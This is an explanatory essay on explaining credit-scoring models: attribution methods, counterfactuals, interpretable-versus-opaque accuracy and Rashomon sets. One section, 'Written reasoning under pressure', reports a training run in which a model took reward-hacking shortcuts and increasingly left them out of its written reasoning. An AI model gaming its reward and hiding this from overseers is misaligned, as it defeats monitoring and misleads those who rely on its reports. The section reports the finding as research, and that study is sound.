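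Rao then asks how long an explanation has to be if people accept small errors. For a predictor whose output changes gradually as its inputs change, one can divide the range of each input into bands and list one output for each combination of bands. With ten bands, two inputs need a list of 100 outputs and twenty inputs need 10<sup>20</sup>. Such a list is always enough, but a much shorter explanation may also work. A weighted sum of twenty inputs, for example, changes gradually and fits on one line. Rao states a matching lower limit on length for every gradual predictor, which can't be right as stated, because a predictor that gives every applicant the same risk also counts as gradual and can be explained perfectly in a few words. Explanations may have to grow this fast in the hardest cases, but the theorem doesn't show whether lending is one of them.

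Rao concludes from these results that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. This applies to a regulator who wants a readable copy of the entire model. But Regulation B requires the reasons for a single refusal, and Rao also argues that an explanation covering only a limited range of cases can be much simpler than the model and still be accurate within that range.

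### Scores that divide the credit

A method that divides a refused applicant's score among the applicant's characteristics might assign +0.1 to income and −0.3 to late payments. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who sees only such numbers can work out how the model would respond if an input changed. The methods it covers include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are both very common.

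Their theorem covers methods that score each input and have two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for a comparison group. Second, if the model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's score depends only on that input's contribution. Both properties seem reasonable, and people often recommend the methods because of them.

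An example shows what goes wrong. Two models score applicants for approval using only their income, and each score changes in a straight line between the incomes in the table.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| $40,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $60,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The applicant earns $40,000. Half of the comparison group earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000, so the group's average score is 0.5 in both models. Income therefore gets +0.1 in both. But a raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B, and the applicant can't tell from the +0.1 which model the bank is using.

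Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pair of behaviours a person might want to tell apart. They treat the question as a test with two success rates, one for recognising a model whose output rises with income and one for recognising a model whose output falls. Tossing a coin gives 50% on each, and always answering "rises" gives 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so the rates add up to 100% either way. They prove that no procedure based on the scores alone can guarantee a higher total.

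The guaranteed rates are for the worst case among all the models the bank might have. The proof requires a family of models flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and quite differently further away. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this condition, but plain weighted sums do not, and the scores usually work well for weighted sums. The comparison group must also include some people whose value for the input in question is not close to the applicant's, as almost any group does.

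A worst case may never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and sampled 20 test cases. They then moved one input at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range to see how the network's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Some simpler methods, which examine only the model's behaviour close to the case being explained, did better on simple tabular data (rows and columns, where each column has its own meaning). On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

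People have used such scores for serious decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which researchers analyzing clinical trials took scores near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's measure of survival. That doesn't always follow, because contributions from different parts of a model's range can cancel out.

The scores are still correct. In the example, +0.1 is how far the applicant's result lies above the group's average. The main reason for refusing Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated borrower changed with the choice of comparison group, but each reason was correct for its group. Readers go wrong when they take the number as advice about what to change, as most refused applicants naturally would.

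### Reasons people give for their own choices

A bank that went back to loan officers would not necessarily get truer explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which psychologists had changed people's behaviour and then asked them about it. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that people who give reasons mostly rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a judgement, and that the reasons are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

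In one of the experiments, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides of snakes and slides of the word "shock", which preceded electric shocks. As they watched, they heard a recording that they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up at the shock slides but not at the snake slides. Afterwards these participants went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but didn't think they were heartbeats. They seemed to have concluded that snakes didn't frighten them much. But when the experimenters asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers didn't reflect that conclusion.

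Another experiment tested whether people notice that their opinions have changed. Students who write an essay against their own view typically move towards the essay's view if they believe they freely chose to write it. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students who had done this what they had thought a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the essay writers, whose opinions had shifted substantially, said they had thought the same all along.

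In the paper's best-known demonstration, customers in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, picked the best and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

One weakness in the evidence is that much of Nisbett and Wilson's review rests on studies that found changes in behaviour but no significant change in what people reported, a pattern that a crude questionnaire could also produce. They tried to check by writing to the original investigators for the correlations between reports and behaviour. Only three could still supply them, and all three correlations were close to zero. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*,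 call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, because it was widely cited but no research programme continued its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection should be expected to reveal. It seems fair to say that a shopper who can't detect the pull of the right-hand side may still know that she was looking for sheer stockings.

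Even on a cautious reading, a loan officer's reasons can fail in the same way as the developer's stand-in. The officer may sincerely cite high credit use, which may predict the officer's refusals quite well, even though something else about the applicant led to the refusal.

### Written reasoning under pressure

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this text can influence the answer, it looks more promising as an honest explanation than one written afterward. But the model may still leave out what it is doing, and training applied directly to the written reasoning can make the omissions worse.

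In training, a model sometimes gets a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, which developers call reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

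Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. This was a small run and not part of any model Google released. In a similar run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning it.

The reasoning still had some value, since nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in it at the end. But an explanation requirement can create a worrying incentive. If people accept or reject predictions based on how good the explanations look, and train the predictor on those verdicts, they will tend to get explanations that look good, whether or not they are faithful.

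### Accounts that are partial and true

Short explanations can easily be false, and people often read more into them than they contain. But the argument from complexity depends on the stronger claim that short explanations *must* misdescribe the model, and there are good replies to that claim.

A bank can explain a complex predictor briefly and honestly if it states which cases the explanation covers and how often it fails. For example, however complex its black box is, the bank can truthfully say, "On last year's applications, a rule based on credit use matched the black box in 90% of cases and in 80% of refusals." It would be false to say only that the black box refuses people who use more than half their credit. Rudin comes close to accepting statements that give their error rates, and suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" or trends instead of explanations. With that label,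 the bank would avoid telling refused applicants that credit use was the reason when it has found only a correlation. The bank would need to recheck the percentages when its applicants change, because a rule that matches the black box well for homeowners may match it badly for students.

An explanation can be true but useless. This is often the case with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a network's output. For one photograph of a dog, Rudin shows two maps that look essentially the same, though one is meant to explain why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute. Each map shows which parts of the picture mattered, but not how the network used them.

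Telling people what change would have altered the result is often more helpful. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who uses 53% of their available credit. The bank reruns the model with 50%, then 45%, changing nothing else, and the model approves the loan at 45%. The bank can now tell the applicant that they would have got the loan with credit use of 45% and an otherwise identical record. This statement is short and exactly true of the model, and the bank can find it without summarising the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of deciding what the user needs to know and then querying the model repeatedly to answer that question.

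This works for Steve too. Hundreds of billions of parameters may have contributed to his $14,200 limit, but the bank can find out what the limit would have been with a higher income by changing that one number and running the model again. His question, "Why is that the limit?", can also mean "What would have made it higher?", which may have a one-line answer. In the thought experiment, only an account of the parameters counts as a true answer, which leaves out this second meaning.

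Interactions between causes limit what such answers can cover. Two changes that would each have secured the loan might fail together, so testing each change alone doesn't show how they combine. With twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant, the bank needs 20 reruns to test each change alone and 190 to test every pair, but more than a million to test every combination. For the lamp with twenty switches, flipping any one switch would have changed the result, so there are twenty equally good answers and none of them reveals the rule.

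The explanation holds only if everything else stays unchanged. Someone who takes out a new loan to pay off a credit card changes several inputs at once, and the bank may have retrained its model by the time of the next application. The explanation still truthfully tells the applicant what prevented approval, though an auditor who wants to know why the model treats credit use as it does will need a different kind of explanation.

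### Idealisation

Some philosophers defend a simple stand-in for a black box even when it describes the black box falsely. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that science relies on models that are known to be false but still give real understanding. The gas law, for example, falsely assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, but it still shows why warming a sealed bottle raises the pressure. Elgin calls such models felicitous falsehoods, and thinks they are acceptable when the inaccuracy doesn't matter for the purpose at hand.

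Will Fleisher applies this idea to machine learning in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics say that a stand-in merely rationalises the black box, since the two work in completely different ways. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models also work differently from the things they represent, and scientists don't usually dismiss them as rationalisations. If Fleisher is right, perfect faithfulness is too strict a standard, and the mismatches that Rudin and Rao point out don't settle whether an explanation is good.

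The comparison with physics is fair up to a point. Physicists know which of the gas law's assumptions are false and when this matters. For example, near the temperature at which a gas turns to liquid, the attraction between molecules becomes important, so physicists switch to a better equation. The developer of a simple stand-in for a black box usually knows less. It is easy to count how often the stand-in and the black box disagree, but the count doesn't show which inputs the black box relied on when they agreed.

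Under Elgin's condition about purpose, whether the stand-in is acceptable also depends on who is using it. A regulator can learn from the rule about credit use whether the bank tends to refuse heavy card users, even if the black box responds to late payments instead. But the same rule would mislead an applicant who is deciding whether to pay off a card, because it wrongly implies that lower credit use would itself improve the chance of approval.

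## When a restriction to explainable models costs accuracy

A bank can avoid stand-ins by using only models that people can follow. Its explanations are then faithful because they describe the model it uses. But its predictions may be less accurate, and statistical theory helps to work out when.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, apply that theory to the explanation requirement. Researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable, so the paper studies the effects of enforcing a requirement, however it defines interpretability. It assumes only that the models a developer might use can be sorted into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A developer under the requirement has to choose from the acceptable models, while other developers can choose from all of them.

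The acceptable models could be decision trees with at most four levels of questions, or image classifiers that pass a vaguer test, such as whether a panel of people finds the highlighted parts of each picture sensible. The analysis doesn't cover a rule like Regulation B, which leaves the choice of model open.

### Choosing from a smaller set

Suppose the developer picks whichever permitted model makes the fewest errors on past cases. Its error rate on new cases has two parts:

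error on new cases = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error rate of the best permitted model. Nobody knows which model that is, and collecting more data doesn't change its error rate. The estimation error is how much higher the chosen model's error rate is than the best permitted model's. It arises because the past cases are a limited sample, which a mediocre model can fit well by luck.

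An explanation requirement can never reduce the approximation error. A developer who can use any model can also use the best explainable one, so the best model of any kind is at least as good. If the best model is explainable, the approximation error is the same with or without the requirement.

Estimation error often moves in the opposite direction, because a developer who considers fewer models gives luck fewer chances. Suppose that every permitted model's error rate on past cases is within 3 points of its error rate on new cases. The chosen model did at least as well on the past cases as the best model did. It can therefore be at most 6 points worse on new cases, 3 because it may have looked better than it is and 3 because the best model may have looked worse. In general:

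estimation error ≤ 2 × the largest gap between past and new error rates

Removing models from the set can't increase the largest gap, so this limit either falls or stays the same.

Restricting developers to explainable models can still raise the estimation error itself. In a hypothetical case, three models are wrong about 0%, 30% and 40% of applicants, and only the last two are explainable. With 20 past cases, an unrestricted developer almost always picks the perfect model, because the others are very unlikely to get all 20 right, so the estimation error is close to zero. A restricted developer choosing between the other two on the same 20 cases will pick the worse one about a quarter of the time if the two models' errors are unrelated, which adds 2.5 points of estimation error on average. Dziugaite and colleagues warn more generally that when the full set contains a nearly perfect model,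 estimation error there can shrink so quickly with more data that the smaller set loses its advantage.

The largest gap depends on the number of past cases and on the capacity of the class of models, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes as, roughly, how flexibly the class can fit any possible sample. Straight lines that separate two groups of points have less capacity than quadratic curves, and the class of all polynomial curves has infinite capacity. For a capacity of *C* and *m* past cases, the standard limit on the gap is proportional to √(*C*/*m*). Large neural networks often predict new cases much better than this worst-case limit guarantees.

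The argument also requires somebody to decide which models are acceptable without looking at the data the developer will use to choose between them. A manager who reads the fitted models and rejects the ones that seem odd breaks this condition. This case is probably common, but Dziugaite and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

### How more data changes the result

Suppose the best model of any kind would misjudge 10% of borrowers, and the best explainable model 12%. With 1,000 past loans, estimation error adds 10 percentage points if the developer chooses from all models and 1 point if the developer chooses only from explainable ones. Both estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of loans, so with 100,000 loans they would be 1 point and 0.1 points.

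| Past loans | Error, choosing from all models | Error, choosing from explainable models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 + 10 = 20% | 12 + 1 = 13% |
| 10,000 | 10 + 3.2 = 13.2% | 12 + 0.3 = 12.3% |
| 20,250 | 10 + 2.2 = 12.2% | 12 + 0.2 = 12.2% |
| 100,000 | 10 + 1 = 11% | 12 + 0.1 = 12.1% |

The explainable models start with a 9-point advantage in estimation error and have a permanent 2-point disadvantage in approximation error. The two cancel out once the advantage has shrunk to 2 points, a factor of 4.5, which takes 4.5², or 20.25, times as many loans. With unlimited data, the explainable models would be 2 points behind.

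The break-even point is very sensitive to the difference in approximation error. If the best explainable model were wrong about 10.2% of borrowers instead of 12%, the lender would need 2,025,000 loans for the flexible models to be as accurate. A small lender and a large one could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which of the two kinds of model is more accurate for them.

The example overstates the benefit of the requirement because it assumes that the unrestricted developer uses the whole set of models even with 1,000 loans. A sensible developer would try both approaches on loans held back for testing, see that 13% is better than 20%, and choose an explainable model voluntarily. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a systematic method of this kind, structural risk minimisation, which works through a series of model classes instead of fixing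 one in advance. Compared with letting a developer choose this way, requiring an explainable model doesn't improve accuracy with 1,000 loans and lowers it by 1.1 points with 100,000.

So a requirement can improve accuracy only if developers would otherwise choose badly, or if it helps in a way the two error terms leave out. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives an example of the second kind. Starting in 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records, including trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and data on underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. Rudin says this made the predictions more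 accurate overall.

### Bias in the statistical sense

In the lending example, the requirement increases approximation error, and therefore statistical bias, by 2 points.

Every developer accepts some bias of this kind, because learning from data is impossible without it. Suppose a developer allowed every conceivable rule for predicting who will repay a loan. Among the rules that fit the past loans perfectly, some would predict that the next applicant will default and others that the applicant will repay, and the developer could not choose between them from the data alone. Restricting the choice to scorecards, smooth curves, or neural networks trained in a certain way gives the developer a reason to prefer some predictions over others.

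Black boxes rely on bias too. The statistician Brad Efron made this point in a published comment on Breiman (2001), *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, a paper that urged statisticians to use black boxes more. Some of these predictors have more adjustable numbers than data points, and Efron argued that their success "must hinge on some form of biased estimation". Developers may introduce the bias openly, by penalising large weights, or less visibly, by pruning a decision tree that has grown too big.

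A statistical bias is therefore worth having if it reduces estimation error more than it increases approximation error. With 1,000 loans, the more biased choice was better by 7 points. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* adds that theory alone can't identify the best balance before learning starts, so a lender has to find it by testing.

### Simple rules that are hard to find

We have assumed so far that the developer can find the permitted model that best fits the past cases. For some kinds of simple model, finding it may be practically impossible.

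Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook example, a formula with three terms. A bank might approve applicants who meet at least one of these descriptions:

- owns a home and has no late payments;
- earns over $60,000 and uses less than 30% of the available credit;
- has been a customer for ten years and has savings.

Most people could follow a rule like this. Suppose the bank has lost the rule but still has records of its decisions, and wants a computer to work out an accurate three-term rule from them. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can reliably do this quickly unless two classes of problem, RP and NP, are the same. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of facts about each applicant. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains, roughly, those it can solve quickly using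 random choices.

Almost all computer scientists believe that RP and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of the P≠NP conjecture in November 2026. P≠NP itself is still unproved, and RP≠NP is a stronger claim.

The computer can easily learn the same rule in a longer form, as a series of tests. Each test combines one condition from each of the three descriptions, such as owning a home, earning over $60,000 and having been a customer for ten years, and an applicant passes by meeting at least one of them. Each description has two conditions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tests. Every applicant the original rule approves passes all eight, because they fit one of the descriptions completely, and the original rule would approve anyone who passes all eight.

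To learn the tests, the computer lists every possible trio of conditions. With 20 yes-or-no facts, each of which an applicant can have or lack, there are 40 conditions and 40³, or 64,000, trios. The computer then crosses out any trio if some approved applicant meets none of its three conditions. The remaining tests reproduce all the bank's past decisions, but there may be thousands of them, too many for anyone to use as an explanation.

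The requirement therefore reduces accuracy here even though a perfect explainable model exists. The longer formula also needs more data. Under the standard guarantees, the number of past cases needed is roughly proportional to 3*n* for the short formula and *n*³ for the long one, where *n* is the number of facts. For 20 facts, the ratio is 60 to 8,000. A developer with unlimited computing power would prefer the short formula for both reasons.

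This result is about the hardest cases, and ordinary problems are often easier. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree, took up to about a hundred times as long to run as the usual method. That matters little when the usual method is very fast. Rudin and colleagues report that GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven end points for the FICO credit records.

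### Breiman's dilemma

Leo Breiman helped to develop the decision tree and invented the random forest, which grows many trees with some randomness in each and lets them vote. In his 2001 paper, he wrote that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" when the aim is prediction, and called this the Occam dilemma. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Nobody could read a vote among a hundred trees the way a person can read a single tree. Breiman had once shown a group of Colorado judges a large tree about court delays, in which one branch separated out a slow district. Afterward he heard one of the judges say he had known all along that the people there were dragging their feet.

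Breiman supported the claim by comparing forests with single trees on ten datasets. The forest misidentified 3.4% of letters of the alphabet, while the single tree misidentified 12.4%. On breast cancer data, the error rates were 2.9% and 5.9%. On diabetes data they were much closer, at 24.2% and 25.3%. He advised statisticians to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

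Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the company now called FICO, disagreed in a comment published with the paper. He had built a credit scorecard with 162 weights from 27 facts about each customer. On the same data, it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network, which had 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that such cases were exceptions, but Rudin thinks they are the norm.

Hoadley's example also supports Breiman to some extent. A typical scorecard at the company used about 15 facts, and the Fat Scorecard outperformed the shorter kind on the original test data and on further samples taken one, two and three years later. The lender could therefore require a scorecard without losing accuracy, but would have lost some if it had also required the scorecard to be short.

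Rudin mainly objects that Breiman tested a poor method of building trees. Breiman's single trees came from CART, a 1984 program that chooses one question at a time and never checks whether the finished tree is the best of its size. The errors he measured could therefore be much higher than the lowest error a small tree can achieve. Rudin doesn't blame him, because the computers of the time couldn't have searched for the best tree.

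Rudin also thinks that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. The risk that someone will commit another crime falls with age and then levels off, which a model with a single weight for age can't represent. A generalised additive model can, because it gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Rudin counts such a model as simple if it fits on a sheet of paper. This is reasonable, but a doctor who wants to add up points at a bedside needs something simpler than a page of curves, so part of the disagreement is about the word "simple".

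### From noise to a simple model

Rudin's other reply uses an observation from Breiman's own paper that very different models often predict about equally well. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30 for an equation, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

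The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one on the same data. The developer decides how large the gap can be. If the best model is wrong 28% of the time and the developer allows one more percentage point of error, the set contains every model of that kind with an error rate up to 29%. A larger set is more likely to include a simple model.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise tends to make Rashomon sets large. A problem is noisy if the available inputs leave the outcome partly undetermined. For example, a borrower may default because of losing a job next year, which no credit record could show. The argument goes from noise to simple models in several steps:

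1. Noise makes the measured error rates of models less reliable.
2. Low error on past cases then becomes a weaker sign of low error on new cases, because flexible models can fit the noise.
3. Developers notice this when they test their models on cases they held back, and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one.
5. Some of these good models are likely to be simpler still.

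A small calculation shows how the first step works. Suppose one model is wrong 5% of the time and another 10%. If noise then reverses a random 20% of the outcomes, the error rates become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. The typical chance variation in the better model's error rate, measured on 1,000 cases, also grows from 0.7 points to 1.3, which makes the remaining gap even harder to detect.

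The second step depends on the amount of data. Semenova and colleagues prove a limit on how much a good model's error on new cases can exceed its error on past ones. The limit rises with noise and falls with the number of cases. A lender with millions of loans may therefore have little reason to simplify its models, even if individual defaults are hard to predict.

For the third step, they added noise to four real datasets and used held-back cases to choose the best depth for a decision tree. The best depth fell as the noise increased.

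The fourth step is less obvious. Allowing a decision tree another level of questions makes a huge number of new trees possible, most of them bad. Semenova and colleagues prove that the share of good trees falls as trees get deeper, under two main assumptions. Every end point of every good tree must classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and there must be enough inputs so unhelpful that no tree using only those inputs is good. On 19 datasets, they also found that the share of good models, either trees or linear models, fell as the models became more complex.

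The last step comes from an earlier paper, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), which proves that a large enough Rashomon set must contain simple models if two conditions hold. First, for every good complex model, there must be a simple model that makes nearly the same predictions. Second, a small change in the predictions must cause only a small change in the measured loss. If the Rashomon set extends far enough around a good complex model, it then also contains the similar simple model.

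They give figures for an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If there are 100,000 complex models and 1% of them are good, 526 simple models are enough to make it at least 99% likely that the best simple model is nearly as accurate as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. Real simple models are not a random sample, however, and may all lie in one part of the larger class, far from any good model.

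Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice, but they suggest comparing different algorithms. If several very different ones reach about the same accuracy on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large, and the developer should look for a simple model before settling for a complex one.

By this argument, a simple, accurate model is likely but not guaranteed in many noisy problems. According to the 2023 paper, the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. "Simpler" in the third step is also relative. Noise might lead a developer to use 200 boosted trees instead of 500, but nobody can follow either model. A model in the Rashomon set can also be slightly less accurate than the best one. With an allowance of one percentage point, it could make 10,000 more mistakes in a million loans.

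Even so, noise weakens the argument from complex causes. Breiman describes noise as the effect of unmeasured variables. A loan default may well have thousands of entangled causes, but if the lender's records don't contain them, no model can use them. To a lender with 20 columns of data, most of the complexity looks like chance. The first premise of the argument can therefore be true of defaults even if the best available predictor is quite simple.

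The amount of noise depends on the inputs, though. Steve's bank has video and browsing data, which may record some of the causes that other lenders can't see. If so, its prediction problem would be less noisy, and a complex model could improve more on the accuracy of a simple one.

### Differences that yes-or-no accuracy hides

The 2023 paper measures accuracy mainly by counting wrong yes-or-no predictions, which can miss some of the accuracy a simple model loses. Suppose two equally large groups of high-risk borrowers have true default risks of 75% and 65%. A complex model estimates each group's risk correctly, while a simple model estimates 70% for everyone. With a 50% cutoff, both models predict that every borrower will default, so they make the same number of wrong predictions even though the simple model's risk estimates are less accurate.

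Both models predict that everybody will default, so both are wrong about the 30% who repay. But the Brier score, on which lower is better, differs slightly:

- complex model: (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 2 = 0.2075
- simple model: 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21

A bank that refuses anyone with a risk above 50% would lose nothing by using the simple model, but an investor who wants to buy the loans could lose quite a lot. Out of 1,000 loans to the riskier group, the investor would expect 300 borrowers to repay, but only about 250 would. Rudin and colleagues think a highly accurate model will probably do well on other measures too, and they may often be right. This example shows why a lender that uses the probabilities themselves should still check them.

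Simple models can also be unfair in ways that an overall error rate doesn't reveal. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) uses a formal model to show a basic conflict between simplicity and equity. Suppose 90% of people with steady work repay their loans and 60% of people without it do, whatever neighbourhood they live in. Two-thirds of people in a rich neighbourhood have steady work, compared with a third in a poor one. A lender that knows who has steady work learns nothing more about repayment from knowing where applicants live.

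Now suppose the lender drops steady work from its scorecard to keep it short. The average repayment rate is 80% in the rich neighbourhood and 70% in the poor one, so an applicant's address now helps predict repayment. If the lender uses it, someone with steady work in the poor neighbourhood scores 70% instead of 90%. As Kleinberg and Mullainathan put it, simplicity has turned disadvantage into bias against the disadvantaged group. A lender could also cause this by never collecting information about work, so an explanation requirement isn't the only possible cause.

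### Problems with little noise

Problems such as recognising objects in photographs have little or no noise, because the input fully determines the right answer. Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate in computer vision and language, and says the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise.

Breiman's results partly fit this pattern. The forest's advantage was large for letters, where the right answer is nearly always clear, and small for diabetes, where it isn't. But the forest was also much better at identifying types of glass, with an error rate of 22.0% against 30.4%, even though both methods made many mistakes. Those mistakes don't necessarily mean the problem is noisy, because the dataset had only 214 cases and many of them may have come from a shortage of data.

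Rudin and colleagues point out that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function produces the outcomes without noise. A bank that builds a simple stand-in for its black box is in this situation, because the black box always gives the same applicant the same score. The stand-in may therefore copy the black box poorly, even if an equally simple model could predict borrowers' actual behaviour as well as the black box does. So Rudin can, without contradiction, reject simple explanations of black boxes and recommend replacing the black boxes with simple models.

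Simple models can be accurate even when the data has little noise. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well because the ten digits look so different from each other. They may slightly overstate how well simple models do. On a similar collection of digits from postcodes, Breiman's single tree was wrong 17.1% of the time and his forest 6.2%.

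Noise does not always make simple models accurate, either. Suppose the lamp with twenty switches has a fault that makes it do the opposite of what it should 20% of the time, and people set the switches at random. The rule about odd numbers is then wrong 20% of the time, and no predictor can do better. A decision tree that checks only nineteen of the switches is wrong half the time, because the lamp's state also depends on the one it leaves out. A small decision tree is therefore no better than tossing a coin, however noisy the lamp is. A developer who had tried only trees might wrongly conclude that no simple model works.

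If simple models do badly on only some cases, a developer can use a black box for those. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies trees that classify some cases and pass the rest to a black box. Suppose an explainable tree is wrong about 12% of applicants overall, but 6% of the clearest four-fifths and 36% of the remaining fifth. If a black box is wrong about 28% of that last fifth, using it for them reduces the total error from 12% to 10.4%. But the fifth of applicants whose cases are hardest to judge then get decisions from a model nobody can follow.

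## Measured accuracy gaps between explainable and opaque models

Researchers measure the loss in accuracy by building explainable and opaque models from the same records and testing them on records that weren't used to build either. They can't try every model, so the measured loss depends on which models they include and how carefully they tune them. They will overestimate the loss if their explainable models are poor and underestimate it if their opaque models are.

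### Interpretable models on 216 datasets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a January 2026 study, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. The outcome is a quantity, such as a price, in 137 of them and a yes or no in the other 79. The researchers tuned each method separately for each dataset and kept a quarter of the records for the final test. They tested no opaque models, so their results can't show how much requiring explanations reduces accuracy.

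The results show that the accuracy gap depends heavily on which explainable model is used. For predicting quantities, the most accurate method was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalised additive model that can also include terms for pairs of inputs. Linear regression came near the bottom, so anyone who compared a black box only with linear regression would overstate how much accuracy is lost by requiring explanations. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight lead, but most of the other methods did about equally well. The researchers couldn't reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best, so a lender has to try several.

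Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, predicted quantities nearly as accurately as the EBM, but the gap was wider on larger datasets. Its formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, and the researchers suspect that their method of choosing a formula penalised length too heavily. This is an example of approximation error, since the short formulas could not represent finer patterns and so gained little from the extra records.

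### Stronger black boxes for tables

For many years, boosted trees were the leading black-box models for tabular data. Tabular foundation models are now strong rivals. These are large neural networks that developers train in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. Given a lender's past loans and their outcomes, such a network can predict the outcomes of new loans without further training.

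Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tested one of these networks, TabICL, on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and 645 to 109,099 records each. TabICL got 83.05% of predictions right in a single run and 83.33% when it averaged 32 varied runs. CatBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, got 81.47% with its default settings, though tuning might have helped.

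They also built KernelICL, a more readable version of the network. It keeps most of TabICL but replaces the last stage with a weighted average of past outcomes. For a loan applicant, it weights each past borrower by their similarity to the applicant, and the predicted risk is the weighted share who defaulted. The most accurate version was correct 82.88% of the time, within 0.2 points of a single run of the original and 0.45 points behind the average of 32 runs.

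To isolate the effect of the new last stage, the researchers also retrained TabICL by the same procedure with an ordinary opaque last stage. This version scored 82.91%, so making the last stage readable barely reduced accuracy.

### Past cases as an explanation

Suppose the network gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to five past borrowers, and the first three defaulted. The predicted risk of default is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 80%. A loan officer can read the five files and judge whether those borrowers resemble the applicant. Doctors and lawyers often reason similarly from past cases.

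However, the version that scored 82.88% spreads its weights so widely that a typical prediction draws on the equivalent of about 29% of the training records, rather than five files. One of the 55 datasets has training records for 19,200 credit card customers, and 29% of that is more than 5,500 people. Every weight can be inspected, but nobody could read that many files for one decision.

When Miftachov and colleagues limited the model to five past cases, it got 81.28% right, and its gap with a single run of TabICL grew from 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The larger gap is probably the better estimate of how much accuracy the model loses by giving a usable explanation. Even so, the five-case version did about as well as CatBoost at its default settings.

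Even with five cases, the network selects which patients count as similar, and nobody can follow how. The researchers checked its selections on a set of diabetes records. Reassuringly, the five patients it selected were especially close to the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index, which medical research treats as the main risk factors. It got 75.3% of these predictions right, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary method of finding similar patients, a difference of only ten patients out of 154.

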